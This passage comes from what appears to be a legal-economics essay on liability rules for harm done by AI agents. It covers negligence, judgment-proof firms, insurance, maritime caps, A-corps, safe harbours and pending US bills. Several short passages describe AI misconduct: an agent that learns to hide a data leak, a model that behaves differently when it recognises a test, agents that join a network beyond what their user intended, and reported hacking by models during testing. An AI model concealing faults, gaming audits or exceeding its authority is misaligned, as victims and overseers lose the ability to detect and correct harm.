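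Under strict liability, the company does not use the agent, because it would lose $100,000 after paying for precautions and leaks. Under a negligence rule that requires testing and monitoring, it uses the agent and spends $300,000 on those precautions. A court would have no reason to find it negligent, because it has taken every precaution worth taking, so it owes nothing for leaks and makes $100,000. The workers bear $200,000 of expected harm, which leaves society $100,000 worse off.

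The same gap affects whether a company uses an AI agent or employees. Suppose clerks could do the work for $350,000, including the damages the company pays for their mistakes under respondeat superior. The company would keep the clerks if it were strictly liable for the AI agent's mistakes. If it were liable only for negligence, it would replace them with the agent, saving itself $50,000 but raising the total cost to society by $150,000.

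Respondeat superior does not fully solve this problem for human workers either, since the firm pays only when the employee was at fault. Arlen and Kraakman write that Polinsky and Shavell therefore propose making firms strictly liable even for accidents that careful employees cause, while judging the employees by a negligence standard. With an AI agent there is no employee to judge, so only the firm's strict liability remains.

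Strict liability can also discourage useful work. If the agent saved employers another $150,000 that the payroll company could not charge them for, its total benefit would be $550,000, which is more than its $500,000 cost, and society would gain from its use. The company would still receive only $400,000 of that benefit, so it would not deploy the agent. This is a serious argument for limiting liability where an AI agent produces large benefits for people who don't pay for it. A subsidy could correct the problem without weakening the incentive to take care, but the government would have to estimate the benefit and fund the subsidy.

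### When the agent has no money

Vicarious liability would matter much less if agents could pay for the harm they caused. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, compares it with a rule that makes only the agent liable. If agents can pay in full and contracts are cheap to write, the choice between the two rules should have little effect. An agent who faced the whole liability would ask for higher pay or a promise of reimbursement, and a principal who faced it could require the agent to repay the damages.

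Most employees cannot pay such damages, and firms can profit from that. Suppose a clerk has $50,000 and a 2% chance of causing the $10 million leak. If only the clerk were liable, the expected unpaid damages would be $199,000 a year. The clerk and the company could split that saving, and the company would have reason to prefer clerks without assets. Sykes adds that companies in this position sell too much of their service, because their prices leave out part of the harm.

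An AI agent has no assets, so if its principal is exempt, the full $200,000 goes unpaid unless the developer is liable. A clerk could pay only a little of it, but also has a job to lose. Suppose that fear of dismissal would keep the chance of a leak at 4% even if the company took no precautions. If the company were exempt, the expected harm would then be $400,000 if it used a clerk and $1 million if it used an AI agent.

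Sykes also explains how a liable principal can pass its incentives on to its agent. If the principal can easily see how the agent works, it can give instructions and dismiss anyone who ignores them. If it can't, it has to tie pay to results, which is expensive because the agent will want extra money for bearing the risk.

An AI agent may be easier to observe than a human one, but bonuses and threats don't work on it, so the company has to restrict its permissions, change its instructions or find a better model. Liability therefore improves an AI agent's conduct mainly through what people spend on design and oversight.

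A possible exception is an agent trained to avoid, among other things, legal costs to its principal. A liability shield would make this agent less cautious, because harming strangers would cost its principal nothing. The agent might also learn that hiding a leak saves as much money as preventing one. Training it to obey the law directly would avoid both problems, if the training worked.

### Companies that cannot pay

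Shavell shows that a judgment-proof company, which cannot cover the damages it may owe, acts as though the harm were no larger than its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely.

If the payroll company has only $3 million, it behaves under strict liability as it would under a $3 million cap, and pays only for testing. Liability may therefore be capped in practice even if legislators never passed a cap. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among companies that sell AI legal services. Many are young and have little money, and they often limit their liability by contract as well. Their customers tend to choose AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, so few could afford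 to sue.

A shortage of assets matters less under a negligence rule, because a company that takes enough care is not liable. Suppose the payroll company has $5 million. Under strict liability, its expected total cost would be $350,000 with testing alone and $400,000 with testing and monitoring, so it does not monitor. Under a negligence rule that requires monitoring, it can spend $300,000 and owe nothing, so it monitors.

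Shavell treats precautions as effort that doesn't reduce the company's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when precautions cost money. In the payroll example, negligence still produces more care after the cost of precautions is deducted from the $5 million, so the ranking evidently depends on the details of the case.

Insurance would solve the problem if companies wanted to buy it, but a company with $3 million has little reason to buy full cover, because it would pay mostly for losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI, concludes that judgment-proof companies will buy enough only if the law requires them to. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies with few assets behave this way and that compulsory insurance can improve the outcome.

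Insurance's effect on precautions depends on whether the insurer can observe them. If the insurer can check whether the company tests and monitors its agent, it can charge $200,000 when the company does both and $500,000 when it only tests, so the company will do both. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same whatever the company does, and a fully insured company has no reason to spend on precautions. Shavell finds that compulsory full cover can then be worse than none, since an uninsured company at least risks losing its own assets.

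Legislators could instead bar companies with too few assets from using risky agents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, objects that this may exclude businesses that ought to operate. If an agent were worth $600,000 a year to a payroll company with $3 million in assets, and cost an average of $500,000 a year with proper precautions, using it would be worthwhile and the company could afford it. A rule requiring $10 million in assets would still prevent the company from using the agent.

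A regulator could also order every company to monitor its agents. This works even if a company has no assets, provided the regulator knows which precautions are worthwhile and can enforce them. But a company that obeyed would still pay nothing for the remaining $200,000 of expected harm, so it would still deploy agents that cost society more than they are worth.

### Reasons not to look

In the example so far, the workers could trace every leak. In practice they often could not, and the evidence they needed might come from the company's own monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman show that in such cases strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for wrongdoing.

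In their example, a firm that does not monitor its employees has five wrongs a year, and the authorities detect one in five. If it monitors, there are only three wrongs, but the authorities detect half of them. With a penalty of $1 million for each detected wrong, the firm expects to pay $1 million if it does not monitor and $1.5 million, plus the cost of monitoring, if it does. A higher penalty would not change the firm's choice, because it raises both expected penalties in proportion.

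The payroll company could face the same problem. Suppose workers trace one leak in five if the company only tests its agent, but half of all leaks if it also keeps monitoring records. Its expected liability is $100,000 either way. Monitoring would cost $200,000 and prevent $300,000 of expected harm, but it would not reduce the damages the company expects to pay.

Arlen and Kraakman were writing mainly about deliberate wrongs by employees, who hide what they do and behave better if they expect to be caught. An AI agent's mistake can go unnoticed even when no one conceals it, as when software wrongly rejects a job applicant. Unlike monitoring employees, monitoring an AI agent prevents harm only if someone uses it to stop the agent or fix the fault. The monitoring records may still help a plaintiff. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, California relies partly on what OpenAI had told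 officials about losing control of its models during testing.

For this reason, Arlen and Kraakman favour duties to monitor, investigate and report. A firm that fulfils these duties should pay less than one that does not. By the 1990s, some American states had gone further and given firms immunity for environmental violations they found, disclosed and corrected. Immunity gives firms a reason to look for violations, but it also lets them ignore the remaining harm when deciding how much to produce.

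Arlen and Kraakman would therefore keep some liability for firms that meet every duty. They set it at the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that on average the firm pays for all the harm it causes. Firms that fail in their duties pay more. Applied to the payroll company, this could mean damages of $20 million for a traced leak if it monitored its agent and $60 million if it did not:

| Precautions | Cost | Chance that a leak occurs and workers trace it | Damages | Expected total |
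|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $60 million | $1,200,000 |
| Testing | $100,000 | 1% | $60 million | $700,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $300,000 | 1% | $20 million | $500,000 |

The company now monitors, and its expected cost equals the cost to society, so it would also leave a $400,000 agent switched off. But the scheme works only if a court knows how often victims detect leaks and the company can pay several times the actual harm. A small company can pay no more than its assets are worth, which brings back the judgment-proof problem.

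Rules about evidence are a more modest remedy. Yao proposes holding missing logs against whoever should have kept them, which would make it less profitable to avoid keeping records. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of AI agents that act for people on online platforms, proposes making the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. It would also let regulators require insurance or a bond from high-risk providers before certifying them.

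### Bargaining between developer and deployer

The payroll company can test and monitor the agent but probably cannot retrain the model. Suppose the developer could reduce the chance of a leak from 2% to 1% by spending $2 million on better alignment. For one customer, this would reduce expected harm by only $100,000, far less than the $2 million cost. But if 50 payroll companies use the model, the same spending would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

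If the payroll companies are strictly liable, they gain that $5 million and should be willing to pay higher fees for the safer model, but they will try to keep part of the gain. If the developer can capture only 30% of it through fees, it earns $1.5 million and does not retrain the model. If the payroll companies are fully exempt, the safer model saves them nothing in damages, and they have little reason to pay extra for it. Shielding deployers from liability can therefore reduce the developer's spending on alignment as well as the deployers' spending on oversight.

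Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this problem with one developer and several competing deployers. The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Because it does not receive the full benefit of its investment, it may invest less than would maximise the companies' combined profits. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they do not do so when each negotiates separately. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise those profits.

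Tsoy finds that the outcome is similar when the developer is liable. In this kind of bargaining, the companies share the gain from a safer model whichever of them would have paid the damages. If the developer's liability falls by $5 million, its customers can press for lower fees. This is close to Sykes's point that principals and agents can reallocate liability by contract.

But many small businesses do not negotiate their fees. If the developer charges everyone a fixed price and is liable, retraining costs it $2 million and saves it $5 million. Developer liability also matters when deployers are judgment-proof, because they would not pay much to avoid damages they could not afford. This problem would be most severe for catastrophes, which the model leaves out.

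Rules that demand too little from deployers may make an AI system less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the paper's model, a developer makes a system partly safe, a deployer improves it, and the two share the revenue. A simplified version shows how a weak rule can backfire. Each point on a safety scale brings in $2 million, which the companies split equally. Adding *s* points costs either company *s*² million dollars.

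Without regulation, each company adds half a point, so the system reaches a safety score of 1 and each company makes $750,000. If the law requires the deployer to bring the system up to 0.9, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the deployer. Safety then falls to 0.9, the developer's profit rises to $900,000, and the deployer's falls to $90,000.

A law that applies to both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.55 and the deployer must bring the total to 1.1, safety improves and each company makes about $800,000. Each wanted the other to do more, and the law requires both to do so.

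Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to how the two studies represent costs, competition and bargaining. An important difference is when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on their shares before either does any safety work, so the developer keeps its share even if it does less of that work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the developer has invested, so neglecting safety reduces the fee it can charge. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest when a developer's price does not depend on how safe its model is.

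Both papers study minimum safety standards, but a negligence rule that requires little of deployers and nothing of developers could have much the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of current law, that a person who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. If several parties can prevent harm, any that faces no liability is likely to do too little to prevent it.

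Dividing liability can leave a company with too little reason to monitor its agent. If the law made the payroll company and the developer each pay half of every loss, the company would expect to pay $5 million for a leak. Monitoring becomes worthwhile only at $6.7 million, so the company would test its agent but not monitor it. Shares that depend on fault can avoid this, because a company that neglects monitoring pays a larger share. Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado adopted such a rule in 2026 for some discrimination claims about automated decisions. The rule divides liability between developers and deployers according to their fault, so a court still has to judge their precautions.

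### One fault in many copies

Sykes assumes that a principal with many agents can bear risk easily, because the agents' accidents tend to balance out over time. If 50 payroll companies each employed a clerk with a 2% chance of causing a leak each year, there would be about one leak a year, and an insurer could plan for $10 million in claims.

Fifty copies of one AI agent may all have the same fault. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance each year that all 50 leak data together and cause $500 million of harm. The average harm is still $10 million a year, but one such year could bankrupt the developer or its insurer.

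The developer's gain from alignment work depends on whether leaks happen separately or all at once. Suppose it is strictly liable and has $100 million in assets. If leaks happened separately, it could usually pay for them, and the $2 million retraining would save it nearly $5 million a year. If all the leaks come at once, it can lose no more than $100 million. Reducing the chance of that from 2% to 1% saves it only $1 million, which is less than retraining costs, so it does not retrain the model.

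Keeping the deployers liable as well would help the workers. A developer with $100 million cannot pay for $500 million of harm, but 50 payroll companies with $10 million each could. If those companies were exempt because only the developer can correct the fault, the workers could recover at most a fifth of their losses. If fees depend on safety, liability would also give the companies a reason to pay for a better model.

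## Proposals to widen the shields: caps, separate companies and safe harbours

A company's assets already limit what it can lose, and some legislators and scholars would add legal limits. They would cap damages, let AI agents act through companies with limited liability, or protect firms that take specified precautions. These ideas have precedents in shipping, Roman law and employment law.

### How shipowners limit what they owe

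A shipowner can often limit its total liability for claims that the nautical-fault exemption does not cover, such as those for deaths or a broken bridge. The US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 sets the limit at the value of the ship plus its "pending freight", the payment for carrying goods on that voyage. The current text applies the limit to losses that occur "without the privity or knowledge of the owner".

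An owner seeks this protection in a federal court, which can require everyone with a claim to bring it there. According to the UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, a guide from a shipowners' mutual insurer, the owner must set up a fund equal to the ship's value after the accident plus the freight, and prove that the cause lay outside its privity or knowledge. If the owner succeeds, the claimants share the fund; otherwise the owner owes full damages.

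When the owner is a company, courts ask what its managers knew or should have discovered. The company usually keeps its liability limit if a captain makes a sudden mistake at sea, but it may lose the limit if its managers send out a ship with a fault they could have found.

Because the court values the ship after the accident, a worse accident can produce a smaller fund. The *Titanic*'s owner tried to limit American claims to about $92,000, the value of the surviving lifeboats plus fares and freight. Congress later required a larger fund for deaths and injuries involving seagoing ships.

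Many other shipping nations follow a convention signed in London in 1976. Its limits depend on a ship's tonnage, so the cap is the same whether or not the ship sinks. They are also much harder to break, and *Pushing the limits* (Carey, 2024) calls them "almost unbreakable". The claimant must prove that the owner personally meant to cause the loss, or was reckless and knew that such a loss would probably result.

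The usual justification is insurance. Carey explains that an owner with unlimited liability might be unable to get insurance and risk ruin on every voyage, or might pay premiums high enough to raise the price of shipped goods. The English judge Lord Denning defended the rule as a convenience but admitted that it "is not a matter of justice".

### The *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power twice in four minutes as it left Baltimore, and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six construction workers died. Within a week the owner, Grace Ocean, and the manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. Schuler (2026), in *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case*, reports estimates that the total loss exceeds $5 billion, of which that amount would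 have covered less than 1%.

The companies ended up paying far more. Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026 (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). The companies had already paid the US government $102 million for the cleanup, and they later settled with the workers' families for undisclosed sums (Simpson, *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, 2026). The civil settlements contain no admission of wrongdoing.

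Maryland settled a few weeks before a trial on whether the companies could use the limit, so no court decided the question. The trial would probably have depended on what people ashore knew. Federal investigators traced the first blackout to a single loose wire, which managers could plausibly have missed. But prosecutors blame the second blackout on a decision to fuel two generators through a pump that could not restart by itself. The Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* announces charges against two Synergy companies and the superintendent ashore responsible for the ship. He allegedly lied to investigators about the pump. These are only accusations, and Grace Ocean is not a defendant.

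The companies paid Maryland about 51 times the limit they had asked for, which suggests they doubted they would get it. The state says it considered their available insurance when it agreed the sum. If insurers covered much of it, owners can evidently buy cover far above the American limit, which weakens the argument that nobody would insure them without a limit. Insurers might still have charged more if they had expected courts to regularly set the limit aside.

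The London convention would limit liability for property damage by a ship of the *Dali*'s size to roughly $60 million, and Maryland would have had to prove recklessness to recover more. The state would have negotiated from a much weaker position.

Other victims lost under a different rule. In *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court barred most negligence claims for financial losses that result from damage to somebody else's property. On 25 August 2026, Judge James Bredar applied that rule to dismiss most of the remaining economic claims, including those of dockworkers who had lost work. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists the surviving claims, which include Baltimore's claim for a damaged water main and four claims for cargo. Before the ruling, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims,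 according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*.

The rule in *Robins* could matter for AI agents too, because much of the harm they can do is financial. If an AI agent damaged a port's cranes, the businesses whose goods were stuck there might have no claim for lost sales, with or without a cap.

Maryland is still pursuing the shipbuilder, Hyundai, which investigators also blamed. The settlement terms could eventually let the ship's owner and manager get some of their money back, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026).

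### A cap for AI agents

Carey examines how these limits would apply to crewless ships. The London convention protects owners, charterers, managers and operators, but not the developers of AI systems. A firm that runs a remote operations centre may qualify only if it has enough control over the ship. Carey would let such firms limit their liability, partly so that claimants can be sure insurance is in place.

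Carey also expects the limit to become unbreakable when AI makes the decisions on board, because claimants will be unable to find anyone at fault. An American owner would find it harder to keep the limit, since it must prove its own lack of knowledge. The American burden of proof would therefore be the better model for a cap on liability for AI agents. It gives managers a reason to investigate warnings, as long as courts consider what managers should have discovered as well as what they knew.

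The American formula for the amount would be useless for AI agents because one copy of an agent is worth almost nothing after an accident. Legislators would need a measure closer to tonnage, such as the deployer's revenue or the number of people its agents deal with.

They would also have to define an accident. The London limits apply to each "distinct occasion", and Carey foresees trouble when one centre monitors a whole fleet, a difficulty that is greater for software. If 50 payroll companies use the same faulty agent and all leak data on the same day, a cap of $3 million per occasion allows the victims up to $150 million in total if each leak is a separate occasion, but at most $3 million if all the leaks count as one.

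The main objection to any cap is that victims bear any loss above it. A low cap can also make precautions unprofitable, as in the payroll example. The best answer is to require insurance up to the cap, as the European Union does for ships that use its ports. Some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies, and a known maximum might persuade them to return. But that argument only supports a cap as high as the cover insurers will sell.

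### The peculium

Another way to limit an owner's risk is to separate the money an agent works with from the owner's other assets. The Roman peculium, the fund a slave managed for a master, worked this way.

Suppose the fund held 1,000 coins and the slave, while managing it, ran up a debt of 3,000 to a supplier. Under the rule Mukherjee and Chang describe, the master owed at most 1,000 unless he had ordered the deal. The supplier might receive less, because the master could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. But the master could not escape the debt by dishonestly emptying the fund.

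If a slave injured a stranger or damaged property, the master generally had to choose between paying for the harm and handing the slave over to the victim. He could therefore lose no more than the slave was worth to him. A modern firm that could settle a claim by handing over a copy of its AI agent would lose almost nothing, because it could immediately start another copy.

### AI agents with their own companies

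Arbel and colleagues propose a modern separate fund, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own an A-corp, and AI agents would run it. It could hold money, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. A public register would list its owners and the digital keys its agents use to sign for it. The agent in charge could give others narrow permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and each signature would leave a record.

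Anything an agent did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not use the scope-of-employment defence and argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but they would still be liable if they ordered the wrong or carelessly created a harmful system. A court could also "pierce the veil" and make them pay the company's debts, for instance if they had given it too little capital or used it to hide a fraud.

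Arbel and colleagues base their case for limited liability on the example of a man who accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant recruits agents built on several companies' models, and one of them connects his home to a defence contractor's network. He had no practical way to foresee or stop this, so they argue that making him pay "supplies no deterrence" and may be unfair. They also argue that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, although they think the law should eventually require registration.

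They would deter the agents instead. An AI agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less money to buy it. Agents running an A-corp would then have a reason to avoid harming people even if obeying the law were not one of their goals. This partly answers Kolt's doubt that fines can deter AI agents, but the deterrent works only if the agents plan far enough ahead to protect the A-corp's funds.

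The argument about deterrence is persuasive for precautions, because greater liability can't make an owner do more if the owner has already done everything practicable. But liability also affects whether people use an AI agent at all. The payroll company's agent in the earlier example was worth $400,000 but cost society $500,000 even with the best precautions, so nobody should have used it. Suppose the company spent the necessary $300,000 on testing and monitoring, and ran the agent through an A-corp holding $100,000. With a 2% chance of a leak, the company would expect to lose $2,000 in damages and make $98,000, while the workers would bear $198,000 of expected harm.

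Even when no user could have prevented a harm, another person might have. The man at home could not have prevented the intrusion, but a developer might have trained its agents to check who owned a network before joining it. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that don't exist yet.

Underfunding is a more practical weakness. For example, the agents of an A-corp with $50,000 might be able to earn it an extra $20,000 by skipping a safety check, with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the A-corp has at most $70,000 to lose, so skipping the check costs it only $7,000 on average. It would need at least $180,000 of its own before the check became worth doing.

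Arbel and colleagues want courts to pierce the veil readily in such cases, but American courts have often been reluctant. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton held shares, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court ruled that the companies' limited means were not enough to make Carlton personally liable. An owner of AI agents could copy this arrangement more cheaply, because setting up another A-corp would not require buying a vehicle.

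Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital costs would discourage people from creating A-corps for every task, but they specify no minimum capital. They expect businesses to check an A-corp's finances before dealing with it. They concede that a pedestrian cannot do this, and argue that registration should therefore be compulsory. The same point supports compulsory insurance equally well, because without insurance, victims may be able to identify the registered company but find that it has no assets.

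An A-corp could still help some victims more than present law does. If the agent that emailed Maria Lopez's employer had acted for an A-corp, its mistake would have counted as the A-corp's own, and she might not have had to show that someone at the shop or the vendor was careless. But she could have recovered only from the A-corp's assets, while under respondeat superior she could also have reached its owners' other assets.

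### Defences that employers earn

Safe harbours depend on what a company does, and American employment law has similar defences. The US Supreme Court created the best-known one in two cases decided on the same day in 1998. In *Faragher v City of Boca Raton*, a lifeguard sued the city because two of her supervisors had repeatedly touched women on the staff and made crude remarks. In *Burlington Industries v Ellerth*, a manager had pressured a saleswoman with threats about her job but never carried them out.

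Supervisors who harass their staff are usually acting for their own purposes, so under the scope-of-employment rule the employer might not be liable. The court held employers vicariously liable anyway, because the job gives supervisors power over their victims, but it allowed a defence if the employer proves two things. It must have taken reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and the employee must have unreasonably failed to use the protection it offered, such as a complaints procedure. The defence is unavailable if the supervisor took official action against the employee, such as dismissing her.

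Boca Raton lost because it had never shared its policy against harassment with the lifeguards. Ellerth knew about Burlington's policy but did not use it, and the court let the company try to prove its defence.

A year later, in *Kolstad v American Dental Association*, the court applied similar reasoning to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. An employer does not owe them for a manager's discrimination if the manager acted against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law, though the victim can still recover compensation. The court worried that the ordinary rules of agency would discourage employers from learning about discrimination and training their staff to avoid it.

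*Kolstad* is the better model for AI agents. It rewards precautions but leaves the employer paying for the harm, which resembles Arlen and Kraakman's advice to keep some liability even for firms that meet every duty. The *Faragher* defence fits badly because it depends on the victim knowing the employer and being able to complain before the harm grows. A pedestrian has no chance to complain about a van's software before being hit. Its exception for official action is more useful. By analogy, a firm would have no defence when an AI agent harmed someone by using powers the firm had given it, such as rejecting a job application or freezing an account.

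### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a much broader safe harbour in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use AI to serve their clients. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a model specification, which describes how it wants the model to behave. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were irrelevant to safety. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known failures and suitable uses, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new fault. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

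The bill assumes that a professional can judge the model's work. Suppose a radiologist uses AI to read scans, and it misses a tumour that a careful radiologist would have seen. The patient can sue the radiologist, who could have read the model's documentation and checked the scan. But if the radiologist acted reasonably in trusting the AI, the patient can't recover damages from the radiologist or the developer, even if the developer was careless. The bill suits AI agents even less, because people use them largely to avoid checking every step.

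Other proposals require more than documents. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. If a customer used a model to commit fraud, the victim could still sue the customer but not the certified developer. California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange, with protection against some claims for injury and property damage.

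Certification appeals to developers because a certifier can tell them in advance what they should do, whereas under a negligence rule a jury decides years later what they should have done. Specialists who inspect many models may also understand the risks better than jurors who hear about one accident. And developers might share more information about failures if doing so protected them from lawsuits.

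### Safety or paperwork

A safe harbour can improve safety only through the conditions developers must meet to qualify. The RISE Act's conditions would make it easier for outsiders to study a model, but they set no standard for how well it must perform. A developer could accurately report that its model missed one tumour in five and still qualify. Disclosure could still help indirectly, because professionals who read and understood the documents might refuse to buy the model.

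The employment defences provide some evidence about what happens when courts reward procedures. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev studied 805 American companies over 32 years in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019). They could not observe harassment directly, so they tracked the number of women managers, because harassment often drives women to quit. That number tended to fall after companies introduced formal complaints procedures, perhaps because people who complained suffered retaliation. It tended to rise after companies trained managers to spot trouble and step in. The number can change for other reasons, but the results give little support to the idea that the usual procedures prevent harassment.

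Independent audits are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but their value depends on who chooses the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

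An AI safe harbour that let developers choose among competing certifiers would recreate the original problem, unless the government checked the certifiers' work and removed bad ones. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an audit of one version may reveal little about later ones.

| Condition for protection | How a company could meet it without preventing harm |
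|---|---|
| Publish test results | Publish bad results and release the model anyway |
| Obtain a certificate | Choose a lenient certifier |
| Install a monitoring system | Ignore its alerts |
| Keep recorded accidents below a set rate | Avoid recording accidents |

A legislature could combine these conditions so that each made another harder to evade. For example, randomly assigned auditors could compare a deployer's alerts with how its staff responded. The legislature could also limit the protection that a company gained by meeting the conditions. The company might escape only punitive damages, as in *Kolstad*, or be presumed careful unless a victim rebutted this with evidence. Even if the conditions turned out to be mostly paperwork, the company would still have a reason to prevent accidents, because it could still be held liable for them.

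### Leaving more to contract

Some critics of tort law, the body of rules that includes negligence and strict liability, would let people settle more of these questions by agreement. Richard Epstein advocated this for medicine in *Medical Malpractice: The Case for Contract* (1976). Patients pay for their doctors' liability through higher fees, so he thought they should be free to accept less protection at a lower price.

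Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell estimated that legal and administrative costs consume about a dollar for every dollar victims receive. They argued that when customers would abandon a dangerous product and regulators already control it, liability may add too little safety to justify that cost.

This reasoning applies to AI agents most strongly when both sides are businesses. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs for a hotel that needs 1,000. The hotel and the agent's vendor can agree in advance on who bears such losses. They know what the chairs are worth, and the hotel may prefer a cheap agent with a spending limit to an expensive one with a guarantee. A court that rewrote their bargain would probably raise the price without making either more careful. Courts would have less reason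 to uphold the terms if the vendor offered the same ones to every small hotel and the hotels didn't read them.

People who never deal with the company have made no bargain with it for the law to respect. Arbel has argued that cheaper contracting technology could eventually change this by making contracts for accidents possible. A pedestrian's phone might agree terms with an approaching van in a fraction of a second, perhaps accepting a lower cap on damages in return for a small payment. But the van's owner would have no reason to pay if the law already shielded it from liability.

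## Proposals to remove the shields

Other American legislators want companies to pay more often for harm their AI agents cause. The attack on Hugging Face led to two new proposals in autumn 2026, and two more were already circulating. Two of the four would require proof that somebody was careless or that a product was defective, while the other two would make a developer pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

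### Reckless design and reckless deployment

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally requires prosecutors to prove that somebody meant to break into a computer, which is hard when an AI agent broke in without being asked.

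The bill would impose liability for lower levels of fault. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises its provisions. An operator would face civil and criminal liability for running an AI agent that it knew would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

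Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. "Reckless" seems too strong for the developer's offence. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, whereas a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. American law rarely imprisons people for negligence, so the developer's offence may attract more opposition than the operator's.

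The civil provisions could matter more to victims. The existing Act already lets them sue hackers, but since 2001 it has barred claims under the Act for negligently designed software. That bar shields developers, and Congress would have to remove it or write an exception for AI agents.

OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. Under this bill, a claim by Hugging Face would probably depend on whether the test environment and monitoring were reasonable safeguards, and OpenAI would owe nothing if they were.

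### AI as a defective product

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat an AI system as a product and let victims sue its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a defective condition would be strict, so the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care", but the victim would still have to prove the defect.

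For a design claim, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A court could infer a defect from an accident of the kind that defects usually cause, which would help victims when nobody can find the fault inside a model. The bill applies these rules to claims of careless design and sets no separate test for strict liability claims, so courts would have to decide when an AI system that makes an occasional mistake is defective.

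The bill covers financial and reputational injury, so Maria Lopez, who lost her job over a debt-collection email, could use it. The vendor that designed the AI debt collector would count as a developer. She could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have required a person's approval before the agent emailed strangers.

The furniture shop would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. But if the vendor were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the shop could owe whatever the vendor would have owed. This would prevent a business from avoiding liability by choosing a supplier with no assets.

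But if the vendor could pay, a court would have to dismiss the shop from the case on request. The bill therefore gives the shop little new reason to check what its agent sends out. Lopez could still sue the shop for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

The bill would also bar a developer from enforcing a contract with a deployer that waives rights, restricts where or how to sue, or unreasonably limits liability for harm. The same would apply to a developer's or deployer's standard terms. A court would have to decide whether the vendor's $20,000 cap unreasonably limited liability for the $400,000 loss.

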